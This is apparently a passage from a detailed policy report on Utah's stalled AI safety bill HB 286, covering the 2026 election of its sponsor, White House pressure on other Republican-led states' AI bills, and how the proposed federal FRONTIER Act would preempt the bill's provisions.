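Outside observers did not credit AI for the result either, and they lack a losing candidate's reasons to blame the price of gas. KUER's *Data center backlash helps sink Utah Senate President Stuart Adams in primary* reported that Damon Cann, a political scientist at Utah State University, also cited the flag and said some voters might have felt it was time for a change. He added that Fiefia was already popular as the House member for part of the district. Taylor Morgan, a political consultant, thought Fiefia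 had run a better campaign. In Utah News Dispatch's *Unpacking Utah's primary upsets* (2026), he said "Doug just worked his tail off" and called McCay's campaign "very vanilla."

Fiefia told The Salt Lake Tribune that he had won by "listening", and that he heard most about affordability, growth and protecting children online. He gave his work on AI some of the credit, saying it had engaged voters because protecting children "will always resonate with Utahns". That explanation concerns the child-protection half of HB 286, and few voters seem to have raised worries about stolen model weights with him.

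Two other prominent Republican legislators lost on the same day, neither to a challenger known for wanting AI safety rules. Senate President Stuart Adams got 34.1% of the vote against two opponents. Representative Trevor Lee, who faced allegations about his business dealings, got about 35% against a popular former mayor. McCay did slightly worse than both, but the three results are so close that it is hard to see a large effect of AI on his.

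There is no public poll of the district to settle the question. Fiefia won by 3,950 votes, so, leaving turnout aside, AI decided the race only if at least 1,976 of his supporters (28%) would otherwise have voted for McCay. That is possible, but it is a lot of people for one issue to sway in a year when so many people were talking about prices.

Analysts disagreed about how much voters were turning against incumbents. In KSL's *How a data center helped topple one of Utah's most powerful lawmakers*, Leah Murray of Weber State University saw a "real anti-incumbency wave", while Morgan attributed the defeats of McCay and Lee to strong challengers. Utah's two Republican members of Congress who faced primaries that day, Blake Moore and Celeste Maloy, both won. Since incumbents could survive, Fiefia's effort probably mattered a great deal.

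### The data center dispute

Some people might take Adams's defeat as a vote against AI. He chaired the state authority that gave initial approval to Stratos, a huge data center that the television investor Kevin O'Leary proposed for Box Elder County in northern Utah. The plan caused an uproar over water, energy and the shrinking Great Salt Lake. Two county commissioners who voted to let it proceed also lost.

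A Morning Consult poll of 802 Utah voters on May 15–18 found that 53% opposed the Box Elder data center and 30% supported it, according to KSL's *New poll shows Utahns have soured on Box Elder data center*. In the same poll, 69% agreed that new data centers' costs to Utah's water and energy outweighed their economic benefits. Deseret News noted that voters had a much more nuanced view of AI itself.

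HB 286 had nothing to do with data centers. A farmer who objects to one because it might use up his water may have no opinion on whether OpenAI should publish a safety plan. The dispute made voters more suspicious of technology companies and the politicians who work with them, which may have helped Fiefia, who campaigned against the industry's money. But voters were already suspicious before the data center. In a 2024 report by the Utah Foundation, a nonpartisan research group, 71% of respondents agreed that Utah's politicians were too beholden to special interests and ignored the will of the people.

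### AI money in Utah's elections

The large sums went to candidates for Congress. In June, two networks of political committees with opposite views on AI regulation spent or reserved more than $1.3 million in Utah's congressional primaries, according to KSL's *The national AI policy showdown is being decided in Utah's backyard*.

Defending Our Values, a political committee that wants safeguards for new AI models, spent nearly $880,000 on ads for Maloy, a Republican, in the 3rd District. Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, runs it. Its money comes from Public First, a nonprofit Stewart founded with Brad Carson, whose other group had criticized the memo. The AI company Anthropic had announced a $20 million donation to Public First in February.

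Think Big, part of the Leading the Future network, reserved $450,000 of television ads for Ben McAdams, a Democrat running in the 1st District. Leading the Future opposes most AI regulation, and OpenAI cofounder Greg Brockman helped fund it.

Maloy won her primary with 65.7% of the vote, and McAdams won his with more than 56%. Neither result shows what voters thought about AI regulation. Maloy was an incumbent who had once been Stewart's chief legal counsel, and McAdams faced three rivals who split the progressive vote.

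The memo created some work for the president's allies. After the White House stopped HB 286, Maloy acted as a go-between while Utah's leaders tried to explain the state's approach to AI to the administration. Stewart, her former boss, said he was "disappointed" that the White House had tried to prevent state regulation, but he was encouraged by its later requests for early access to test new models.

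In Fiefia's own race, the known AI-related contribution was far smaller. The Washington Examiner found that Encode gave his campaign $10,000 on January 14, five days before the date on the introduced version of HB 286. Fiefia did not respond to the Examiner's request for comment. He had been fighting for state AI laws since at least June 2025, so it is more likely that Encode supported him because of his views than that he wrote the bill for the money.

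The donation is still awkward, because Fiefia spent the campaign denouncing money from AI super PACs and "tech oligarchs", according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. Encode is not a super PAC or a tech oligarch, but its main funder in 2023 was the philanthropic network of eBay's founder.

On the day Fiefia won, Alex Bores, the Democrat who wrote New York's RAISE Act, lost a congressional primary in which Leading the Future had made him its main target. The winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the act. Axios concluded that challenging the AI industry "isn't proving politically toxic". The evidence supports that conclusion better than the critics' stronger prediction that politicians who sided with the industry would lose their seats.

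### The 2027 session

Kirk Cullimore, the Senate majority leader to whom the White House reportedly sent the memo, lost his seat in November to a Democrat, Shana Anderson, by more than 3,600 votes. He had been the favorite to replace Adams as Senate president.

AI does not seem to have been the reason Cullimore lost. Anderson told a reporter that she disliked his support for school vouchers and for a law on public unions that the legislature later repealed, according to KSL's *Cullimore concedes Utah Senate race to Democrat who wants new leadership*. She did not know he was the majority leader when she decided to run. Cullimore blamed the national mood, and Democrats did retake both chambers of Congress that week.

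Senate Republicans chose Evan Vickers as the chamber's next president and Chris Wilson as majority leader, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *'We've got to do a better job'* (2026). Vickers is not known to have taken a position on HB 286. Michael McKell, who was to have presented the bill in the Senate, became majority whip, so Fiefia will have a former ally among the Senate's leaders when the session opens on January 19.

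If Fiefia introduces a new version in the Senate and gets it through, it may have a harder time in the House. Republicans there kept Mike Schultz as speaker and Casey Snider as majority leader. Snider made the motion that circled HB 286, and Schultz said the bill went well beyond protecting children.

Republicans were also on track to lose more than a dozen legislative seats, including enough in the House to end their two-thirds majority there. If Utah's Democrats resemble those in the national polls, most of the new Democratic legislators will be open to regulating AI, so Fiefia would need fewer Republican votes. But Republicans will still control both chambers and decide which bills come up.

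A bill limited to children would probably have the best chance. Schultz supported Fiefia's companion chatbot bill in 2026, Governor Cox wants a version of it in 2027, and the White House has accepted similar bills elsewhere. A new bill on catastrophic risk would have to overcome the same objections as before, although Cox has since asked Congress for some of the same rules.

Fiefia has promised to keep working on AI but has not committed to a particular bill. "The chamber may change, but the issues and my focus won't," he told Axios in June. After the November election, he listed affordability, parental rights, growth and protecting children online as his priorities. On November 29, Broadband Breakfast still treated it as an open question whether he would introduce another bill on frontier AI in 2027.

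## Did the White House press other Republican states?

In early 2026 White House officials discussed AI bills with legislators or state leaders in at least five other Republican-led states. PYMNTS's *White House Pressures GOP-led States to Back Off AI Regulations* (2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, names Florida, Nebraska, Missouri, Tennessee and Louisiana alongside Utah. The main bills in those states seem to have failed or stalled, though it is often hard to tell how much the White House contributed.

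| State | Main bill | Reported contact | Best evidence of contact | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | Safety plans for frontier models and chatbots | Phone call about the bill | Sponsor's statement in committee | Cut to chatbots, then died |
| Nebraska | Safety plans for frontier models and chatbots | Talks with legislators and the governor's office | Unnamed sources | Replaced by a chatbot bill, then died |
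| Florida | Limits on chatbots for minors, among other things | Contact with the House speaker and his staff | Unnamed sources | Passed the Senate twice, no House vote |
| Louisiana | Nearly 20 bills on many subjects | Two calls with the Senate president | Senate president, on the record | At least seven withdrawn, some others passed |
| Missouri | Liability for harm caused by AI | Call with the sponsor | Sponsor, on the record | Stalled in the Senate by April |

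### Tennessee

Senator Ken Yager's SB 2171 closely resembled HB 286. It required safety plans from frontier developers with at least $500 million in revenue, according to BillTrack50's *TN SB2171* (2026). It also required child safety plans from chatbot companies with at least $25 million, including some that HB 286 would not have covered because they had never trained a frontier model.

On March 24 Yager told a Senate committee that the bill was "dear to my heart", according to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*. The White House called on the morning of April 7. That day Yager asked another committee to remove the rules for frontier developers and said the White House had suggested the change.

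This is the best evidence from any of the five states, since a Republican sponsor said it publicly and on the day it happened. His statement may also have helped him by giving colleagues who were nervous about the White House less reason to vote no. A week later, Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, which helped shape HB 286, gave a similar account to a state advisory council. He said the White House had reviewed the Tennessee bill and the sponsors had used its feedback, according to StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026).

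The amended bill resembled the child-protection half of HB 286. Large chatbot companies would have had to publish child safety plans, summarize their risk assessments before releasing new models, and report serious incidents within 15 days. Fines would have reached $50,000 per violation. These details come from a machine-generated summary, Citizen Portal's *Committee narrows AI bill to child‑safety reporting and transparency; advances to calendar* (2026), but they fit what Yager said. So in April the White House apparently accepted most of the duties toward children that it had opposed in February as part of Utah's larger bill.

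The bill died anyway. The Senate sent it back to committee on April 15. The House passed its own version 94–0 the next day, according to LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026), but the Senate never voted on it.

The senators' reasons are not clear. Industry opposition is a more likely explanation than White House pressure, since it would have been odd for the White House to ask for changes, get them and then kill the bill. NetChoice, a technology trade association, argued that even the bill's child-safety rules singled out AI companies and so fell outside the White House's proposed protection for state child-safety laws.

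Jason Zachary, the bill's House sponsor, accused the Senate of giving in to lobbyists over a different AI bill, according to The Center Square's *School choice, immigration bills mark session’s last day*. That bill would have made it a felony to train AI to encourage suicide, but legislators reduced it to a study. Senator Adam Lowe rejected the accusation. The only binding chatbot bill that Tennessee passed bars chatbots from posing as qualified mental health professionals, according to the *Research Plan* (2026) from TACIR, the state commission carrying out the study.

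### Nebraska

Nebraska Senator Tanya Storer's LB 1083 combined rules for frontier developers with rules for chatbots with at least 10 million monthly U.S. users. The Nebraska Legislature reported that she told a committee the bill complied with Trump's December order, which she said let states limit AI where minors were concerned. Nobody testified against the bill at its February 9 hearing, but CCIA (2026), another technology trade association, opposed it in a letter in March.

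Axios reported that White House officials had pushed for changes to Nebraska's LB1083 and that legislators had narrowed the bill to chatbots. "Narrowed" is a little misleading, because the committee deleted Storer's entire text and replaced it with another senator's bill, the Saving Human Connection Act, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1083* (2026).

The replacement was much tougher in some ways. It would have kept chatbots with humanlike features away from minors, required age checks, and let users and parents sue for at least $100 per incident. It also had no revenue threshold, so it would have covered startups.

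The Nebraska Legislature's *Amendments to LB1083* (2026) is dated March 11, nine days before the White House published its proposals for Congress. No public account dates the White House's first contact with Nebraska, so that contact may not have prompted the replacement.

There is more reason to think the White House helped end the bill. Storer gave up on it, and the legislature indefinitely postponed it on April 17, according to LegiScan's *NE LB1083* (2026). She said she was disappointed that "states are being told to wait". After talking with the White House, Governor Jim Pillen's staff indicated that keeping federal broadband money mattered more than regulating AI, according to PYMNTS. That account is secondhand, but it is consistent with Storer's.

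Pillen was willing to regulate chatbots. On April 14 he signed the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026), which included a separate Conversational Artificial Intelligence Safety Act. Storer has since proposed a study of what the state should do about AI's risks to public safety.

### Florida

Governor Ron DeSantis wanted an "Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights". The version before the Senate in April would have banned companion chatbots for minors, required chatbots to remind users that they were not talking to a human, and let parents opt their children out of AI software in elementary school, according to WLRN's *Florida Speaker kills DeSantis’ AI regulation, vaccine repeal bills* (2026).

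On February 23, The Daily Signal's *White House Takes Stand Against DeSantis AI Bill* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said the White House had contacted Florida House Speaker Daniel Perez and his staff about opposing the bill. The state Senate passed it in early March. Axios reported that Perez, a Republican, refused to bring it up and said he shared the White House's view of state AI laws.

DeSantis tried again by adding AI to the agenda of a special session. The Senate passed the bill on April 28. Erin Grall, a Republican who thought it too weak, cast the only vote against it. Perez said that nobody had filed a House version and that the House would deal only with redistricting. He also told reporters that the federal government should take the lead on AI, because "this is bigger than just one state".

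Perez probably needed little persuading. He had been feuding with DeSantis since becoming speaker, and on the same day he refused to consider the governor's vaccine bill, in which the White House had no known role. The White House may have given him a respectable reason to do what he already wanted to do.

### Louisiana

By the end of March, six Louisiana legislators had confirmed they were shelving a total of seven AI bills, according to Louisiana Illuminator's *Louisiana scraps some, but not all, AI proposals after Trump threats* (2026). The bills dealt with health insurance decisions, medical treatment, hiring, imitations of artists, and chatbots that talk to children. As reported, none was a frontier-model bill like HB 286.

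Louisiana Senate President Cameron Henry said he had spoken with the White House twice by phone. He agreed to pause state action at the administration's request, but warned, "We can't sit around and wait forever." Representative Vincent Cox, a Republican, said Governor Jeff Landry's office had asked him to shelve two bills. Cox liked the bills but thought the rural parts of the state needed the broadband money more.

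Jay Luneau, a Democratic senator, gave the same reason for dropping his health insurance bill, so party loyalty cannot be the whole explanation. He may have been too cautious, since Indiana's Republican governor signed a bill limiting automated decisions on health claims that same session, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026). But Luneau could not easily have known which bills were safe, because the Commerce Department had not published its list of "onerous" laws. Even Henry said of the AI bills, "I don't know what we're doing with them."

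Some legislators kept pushing their bills and had more success. Bills against AI-generated sexual images of children passed at least one chamber unanimously. In June, Landry signed a bill on AI in political advertising, according to LegiScan's *LA HB459* (2026). That was one of the subjects legislators had refused to drop in March.

### Missouri

Senator Joe Nicola's bill would have required that a person or organization always be held responsible for harm caused by an AI system, with courts deciding which one. It would also have barred AI from owning property or marrying. Two of Nicola's fellow Republicans held up the bill during debate, according to Missouri Independent's *Missouri AI regulations stall as lawmakers fear loss of rural broadband funds* (2026). One of them, Jamie Burger, read all of Trump's December order aloud.

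They were worried about roughly $900 million in broadband money that Missouri had been awarded but had not assigned to building networks. If a senator thought there was even a 5% chance of losing it, the expected loss was $45 million. That was a lot to risk for a bill on AI liability, especially for a senator whose constituents lacked decent internet service.

Nicola then called Alex Meyer, who ran the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs, the office behind the Utah memo. The Daily Signal's *White House Strong-Arms 2 More States on AI* (2026) presents this as the White House calling Missouri, but Nicola says in the article that he made the call. Meyer told him that the bill was too broad, that some penalties were "a bit steep", and that it could hold developers back.

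Nicola disagreed but offered to soften the rules for developers, and by April 10 he was on his eleventh draft. He said the White House had promised him a call with its AI policy staff, but a week later the call had not happened. The bill was still stalled later that month. Nicola blamed the broadband threat more than anything Meyer had said, and his colleagues' remarks in the debate support his explanation.

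### Was this ordinary lobbying?

A White House official called these contacts routine coordination, according to the Journal, and a source told Axios that the Tennessee and Nebraska bills had come up in "broader conversations" about the president's priorities. In a statement, the White House said it was "eager to work with partners" on a national framework. One Republican state legislator, whom Axios did not name, complained about "unelected bureaucrats weighing in on issues they shouldn't be".

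The legislator's objection is weak. Talking to state officials is the office's job, and a governor's staff would readily call Congress about a federal bill. Meyer's comments to Nicola were the kind any lobbyist might make.

The money makes the administration's description less convincing. A state legislator can more easily ignore a lobbyist's opinion of a bill than a warning that the bill might cost the state hundreds of millions of dollars. Legislators already knew about the order, so White House officials did not have to repeat that warning on the phone. Broadband Breakfast's *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding* (2026) reports that several Louisiana legislators had heard that officials were threatening to withhold the money. Nicola did not report any such threat from Meyer.

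The White House's methods differed from state to state. In Utah it objected in writing and offered no amendments. In Tennessee it objected by phone and suggested a cut to the bill. In Florida it approached a speaker who already agreed with it, and in Louisiana the governor's office passed on its message. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Bloomberg Government that the people intimidated were those who "occupy a choke point in politics". That describes Henry better than Perez, who does not seem to have felt intimidated.

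The Utah memo gave White House critics a damaging quotation to use in articles. Phone calls reduced that risk, because a call usually leaves nothing to quote unless the legislator talks about it. No similar memo to another state has become public, but it is unclear whether officials changed their approach because of the reaction in Utah.

The calls may have hurt the administration in Congress. A person involved in the Tennessee bill told The Daily Signal that it made little sense to intervene in the home states of Senators Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, whose votes the administration wanted for its national framework. This person said the intervention had "sabotaged a lot of negotiation".

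### What would the White House accept?

MultiState concluded that the administration was blocking safety rules like California's while letting states regulate companion chatbots. The Tennessee amendment fits this conclusion well, as do the chatbot laws that Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska enacted in 2026 (Fortune, 2026). The child-safety exception in Trump's order would also result in roughly the same division if it applied to each part of a bill separately.

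Missouri suggests a second objection, to making developers pay for harm their systems cause, which fits the White House's March proposals.

Florida is the hardest case to explain. News accounts of DeSantis's bill mention no rules for frontier developers, and much of it was about children. If the unnamed sources were right, the White House opposed it anyway. Officials may have disliked something else in the bill, such as its limits on using people's likenesses, or they may have been less tolerant of chatbot rules in February than in April. They may also have thought a flat ban on companion chatbots for minors went too far, though they did not publicly object to the stricter Nebraska replacement.

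A sponsor who wanted the White House's approval in the spring of 2026 would therefore have had a better chance with a bill about children and chatbots that required plans and reports and left out frontier models. Even with that approval, Yager's bill did not succeed.

### Illinois

Illinois, which Democrats control, went much further than Utah would have. According to *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line* (Duball and White, 2026), its SB 315 requires frontier developers to publish safety plans and undergo annual independent audits, which no other state had required.

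The bill passed the Illinois House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to Law360's *State Privacy & AI Watch*, and Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it in July. Democrats held 78 of the House's 118 seats, so at least 32 Republicans voted for it. They had less to fear than Republicans in Utah because nobody expected them to control the legislature, and voting no would not have stopped the bill.

There is no public sign that the White House tried to stop Illinois's SB 315. An appeal to party loyalty would not have worked on Pritzker, but the broadband threat might have, as it had with Democrats in Virginia. But by the time Illinois legislators voted, the Commerce Department was more than two months late with its list, and the threat may have looked less serious than it had in the winter.

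## Would federal legislation bar a state law like HB 286?

No federal law in force in early December 2026 would stop Utah from enacting and enforcing HB 286. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would bar most of HB 286's rules on catastrophic risk but would probably allow its child protection plan and whistleblower protections. One of the FRONTIER Act's two lead sponsors has since announced a revision that would reportedly let states go further than the federal rules.

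### Could Utah enforce it today?

Neither the December order nor the memo changed what Utah's legislature may enact. A federal agency can override state law with a regulation only if Congress has given it power over the subject. No agency seems to have issued such a regulation on AI safety. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025.

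If Utah had passed HB 286, an AI company or the Justice Department could still have asked a court to strike it down. One argument would have been that the law interfered with interstate commerce. That argument would probably have failed, as it did against California's pork law, because the bill treated companies in Utah and elsewhere alike. A challenger would have had to show that the burden on commerce clearly outweighed the benefits to Utah, which is hard when the largest AI companies already do much of the same paperwork for California.

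HB 286's weak point was that, unlike New York's RAISE Act, it did not require a model to have any connection to Utah. Read literally, it would have required a company with no customers in Utah to report a child's injury in Maine to an office in Salt Lake City. Courts are suspicious of state laws that regulate conduct entirely outside the state's borders. A judge might have read the bill as covering only companies that do business in Utah, and legislators could have added that limit in one sentence.

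The First Amendment was a bigger risk. Courts usually let states make companies disclose plain facts about their products, but they are warier of laws that make companies give opinions on disputed subjects. In 2024 the federal appeals court for California and other western states blocked a California rule that required online businesses to assess and reduce the risk of children seeing harmful material on their services. The court thought the rule forced companies to give opinions about speech and pushed them to censor it. Utah is in a different circuit, so its federal courts would not have had to follow that decision.

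HB 286's child protection plan looks a lot like that California rule, since it would have made companies assess whether a chatbot's words could seriously distress a child. The state could have replied that companies chose what went into their plans, and that a chatbot encouraging self-harm is more like a dangerous product than a published opinion. The public safety plan dealt mostly with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so it was probably safer from a legal challenge. Congress has been more willing to leave child safety to the states, but the child protection plan may have been easier to challenge in court.

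The two cases the Justice Department entered in 2026 concerned laws on discrimination and fake nude images, so they do not settle these questions. California's SB 53, which is much closer to HB 286, was still in force in November.

### What the White House asked Congress to do

The White House's March 20 proposals were recommendations, so they did not change the law either. If Congress had followed them and barred states from regulating AI development, Utah probably could not have required the public safety plan or reports on internal use, because both concern how companies develop models and use them before release.

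The proposals would have exempted state child safety laws, so the child protection plan should have survived. But the industry might have argued, as NetChoice did in Tennessee, that this exception did not cover rules singling out AI companies. Congress would have had to settle the question in the wording of a bill.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had helped defeat the 2025 moratorium, also released a draft in March. It would have required AI developers to take reasonable care to avoid harm and set federal rules for chatbots that children use, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The draft also raised a much larger dispute than the one over state AI laws, because it would have phased out Section 230, the law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post.

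### The three-year freeze

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would have frozen state AI laws for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The advocacy group Public Citizen described the freeze more narrowly, as a ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*.

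Unlike the moratorium the Senate rejected in 2025, the draft offered federal rules in place of the state rules it would have blocked. The federal rules covered transparency, incident reports, whistleblowers and outside verification of companies' safety work, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Utah would have lost the power to enforce much of HB 286 for three years, but companies would have had similar duties under federal law.

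A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The Institute for Law & AI also opposed the draft as written, joking that it was a true bipartisan compromise, "which means that everyone hates it". But the institute thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

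On June 16, 203 state legislators from 42 states, including Fiefia, asked Congress to remove the freeze. The signers were 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). They warned that the technology industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court" against state laws, Broadband Breakfast reported.

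That fear was reasonable. A company facing an expensive state rule could argue that the rule regulated development, and a judge might suspend the rule until the case was decided. If that took two years, even a state that eventually won would have lost most of the benefit of its law.

Almost twice as many Republicans signed this letter as had signed the one to Trump in March.

### The FRONTIER Act

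Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill on July 23, with two other Republicans and two other Democrats. Obernolte's office said the bill would create a uniform national standard and "prevent a patchwork of state regulations" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)).

Much of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) resembles the half of HB 286 that came from California. The federal bill uses nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same threshold of 10^26 computing operations. It would require large developers to publish and follow a safety plan, and to report on their internal use of models every three months.

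In several ways the federal bill is tougher than HB 286:

- Companies would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, not 15 days.
- Any loss of control of a frontier model would count as an incident, even if it hurt nobody and did not raise the risk of a catastrophe.
- Large developers would need an independent audit every year.
- The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation per day, so a company that went 30 days without a plan could owe $30 million.
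- The commerce secretary could temporarily stop a company from developing or using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

Section 9(b) would stop states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification related to that risk, and incident reports. Unlike the June draft's freeze, this ban has no end date.

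Under Section 9(c), states could still enforce general laws that do not target AI developers, regulate how businesses and individuals use AI, and set rules for their own governments' AI systems. They could also pass laws "specifically relating to the protection of minors" from harm caused by the use of AI, including laws on content that promotes self-harm.

### HB 286, part by part

If Congress passed the July version, it would probably affect HB 286 as follows:

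| Part of HB 286 | Could Utah enforce it? | Federal equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the public safety plan and summaries of catastrophic risk | Almost certainly not | Similar, with a yearly audit |
| Following the public safety plan | Unclear | Same duty |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Almost certainly not | Stricter |
| Quarterly reports on internal use | Almost certainly not | Nearly identical |
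| Ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Probably not | Much narrower |
| Child protection plan and summaries of risks to children | Probably | None |
| Reports of child safety incidents | Probably | None |
| Whistleblower protections | Probably, with some doubt about the internal channel | None |

The public safety plan is the requirement that section 9 would most clearly bar, because states could not make companies disclose their policies for managing catastrophic risk or the results of their safety tests. But HB 286 also required companies to follow their plans, which is not a disclosure. Utah could argue that it can still require Larch, the invented company with $2 billion in revenue, to keep and follow a safety plan, as long as Larch does not have to show it to anyone. Even if a court agreed, the attorney general would have trouble enforcing that requirement without being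 able to read the plan.

Under this wording, a state law requiring a "kill switch" would also seem to fall outside the three areas, since it requires no disclosure, audit or report. States could then dictate part of a model's design but not require a summary of its safety tests. The sponsors probably did not intend this, and a court could still strike down such a law if it obstructed the federal system.

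The meaning of "new" is also unclear. It could refer to duties that states create after Congress acts, which would leave existing state laws in place. But the sponsors' July explanation, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), says the clause is aimed at laws like California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, all of which already existed or nearly did. "New" could also mean duties that federal law does not already impose. In that case Utah might be able to copy the federal rules, though it would gain little.

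Utah could still receive the incident reports and quarterly reports that companies send to the Commerce Department if its attorney general opted in. The attorney general could also sue to enforce the federal rules. In some ways that would give Utah more power over AI companies than HB 286 did, although the information would go to its attorney general rather than its AI office.

It is less clear whether the federal bill would override HB 286's ban on misleading statements. Utah could argue that forbidding a company to lie is different from requiring it to disclose something, but the ban also covers misleading omissions, which comes close to requiring disclosure. The federal bill forbids only knowingly false statements in the report a company publishes about each model, so a false claim in a press release would not violate it. Utah could still use its general law against deceptive business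 practices.

### Children and whistleblowers

Section 9 should not bar the child protection plan. The disclosures it bars all relate to catastrophic risk, and a chatbot that harms one child does not create that kind of risk. Even if a court read the ban more broadly, the exception for minors should protect the plan. That exception covers laws written specifically about AI, which would answer the objection NetChoice raised in Tennessee.

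The requirement to report child safety incidents depends more heavily on the exception. The federal bill defines incident reporting to include safety incidents "involving an AI model" and failures of safeguards, and it does not always require a link to catastrophe. A report that a chatbot had urged a boy to hurt himself would fit that definition, but a law requiring such a report is plainly about protecting minors.

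HB 286 complicates this slightly because a single sentence requires reports of both child safety incidents and critical safety incidents. A court would have to block that requirement for incidents such as thefts of model weights but leave it in force for incidents in which children are injured. A clause in HB 286 allows this by keeping the rest of the law in effect if a court finds one application invalid.

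Suppose HB 286 and the FRONTIER Act had both passed and the federal reporting system was running. If Larch discovered that an intruder had stolen its newest model's weights, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department and would not have to tell Utah's AI office. If it discovered that its chatbot had persuaded a 15-year-old to hurt himself, it would have 15 days to tell Utah's AI office, but the FRONTIER Act would not require it to tell the federal government.

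Whistleblower protections are not among the three areas closed to states. Section 9 covers disclosures by "a developer", and an engineer who writes to the state is not the developer. Utah could therefore probably let that engineer sue for reinstatement and double back pay. HB 286 protects employees who report a substantial threat to public safety even if the company has broken no Utah rule, so this protection would still be useful without the public safety plan.

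The anonymous internal channel is a little less certain to survive. HB 286 requires a company to give the employee who used it monthly updates on its investigation. If the complaint was about a biological-weapons test, those updates could reveal how the company manages catastrophic risk. The company could then argue that section 9 applies, since it covers disclosures to any "other person", although that would be a strange way to read a clause about public transparency.

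Congress would leave a gap if it blocked state whistleblower protections, because the FRONTIER Act contains none. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, whistleblowers would have no way to report violations of the federal rules. The June draft included protections for them.

### What could fall between the two laws

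The FRONTIER Act could leave some companies with fewer duties than they have now. A developer would have to publish a federal safety plan only if it had more than $50 million in revenue and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. HB 286 would have required a plan from a company with $600 million in yearly revenue that trained a frontier model after spending only $400 million. The federal bill would not, and Utah could no longer require one. However, a startup with $100 million in revenue that had spent $1 billion would be exempt from most of HB 286 but would still have the federal duties.

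The bill could also stop California from enforcing its safety-plan rules months before federal ones replaced them. Developers would have up to a year after the bill became law to publish their federal plans, and the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up its reporting system, but preemption under Section 9 has no such delay. Congress could easily fix this by making preemption start on the same day as the federal duties.

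The bill would also leave much of the patchwork of state laws in place. At a panel in Washington on December 1, Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade association CCIA, complained that some laws require companies to check users' ages while others restrict the personal information they need to do so. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Schruers wanted a consistent national standard. His example is a good argument for a different federal law, because it concerns online safety and privacy, which section 9 of this bill mostly leaves to the states.

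### Trahan's revision

On November 19 Trahan published a new explanation of the FRONTIER Act. According to Broadband Breakfast, the act would let more protective state laws stand, but section 9(b) of the July bill plainly would not.

The two documents describe different versions of the bill. A Targeted News Service listing shows that Trahan was explaining an "updated" bill whose full text she had not yet published. Her office's July explanation matches the July bill. The change is therefore a new proposal, and it is unclear whether Obernolte and the other sponsors accept it.

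The revision would make federal law a minimum standard that states could exceed. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, cites the Clean Air Act as a model because it sets national standards and lets states adopt stronger ones. At the December panel, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center also wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections.

A federal floor would give HB 286 only limited help. The bill's 15-day deadline would be pointless for incidents that companies had to report to the federal government within 72 hours. HB 286's rule that companies publish risk summaries before releasing a model would go further than the federal bill, which lets them publish at the same time. It is less clear whether sending Utah a second copy of a federal report would count as "more protective". Utah's AI office could have avoided that dispute by using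 its power to set alternative reporting procedures.

A federal law that set only minimum standards also would not stop the White House from opposing a state bill. The White House objected to HB 286 in February, when no federal law barred Utah from passing it.

### Where the bills stand

Congress had not enacted any of these proposals by early December. Blackburn's plan and the Great American AI Act began as drafts, and the Great American AI Act led to the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) recorded in September that the House had taken no action on the bill since sending it to two committees on July 23. Trahan was still rewriting it in November.

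Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress begins in January will lapse. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress. Axios predicted in June that if they won the House, they would probably work from their own AI framework rather than Trahan's deal with Obernolte. Trahan's revision may therefore be a better guide to the next bill than the July text, though Democrats could drop preemption.

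A federal bill would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026), Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom argues that preempting state AI laws will require a bipartisan compromise. He quotes Trump's demand from November 2025 that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard". A federal minimum standard that lets California add stricter rules would not meet that demand.

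The administration's most detailed known position on state laws is still the one it published in March. It is unclear whether Trump would sign even the July version of the FRONTIER Act. The bill would deliver much of the preemption he wants, but it would also create new federal powers over AI companies, and in September he said the government already had plenty of power. It would also limit his own power, because the president could restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's procedure.

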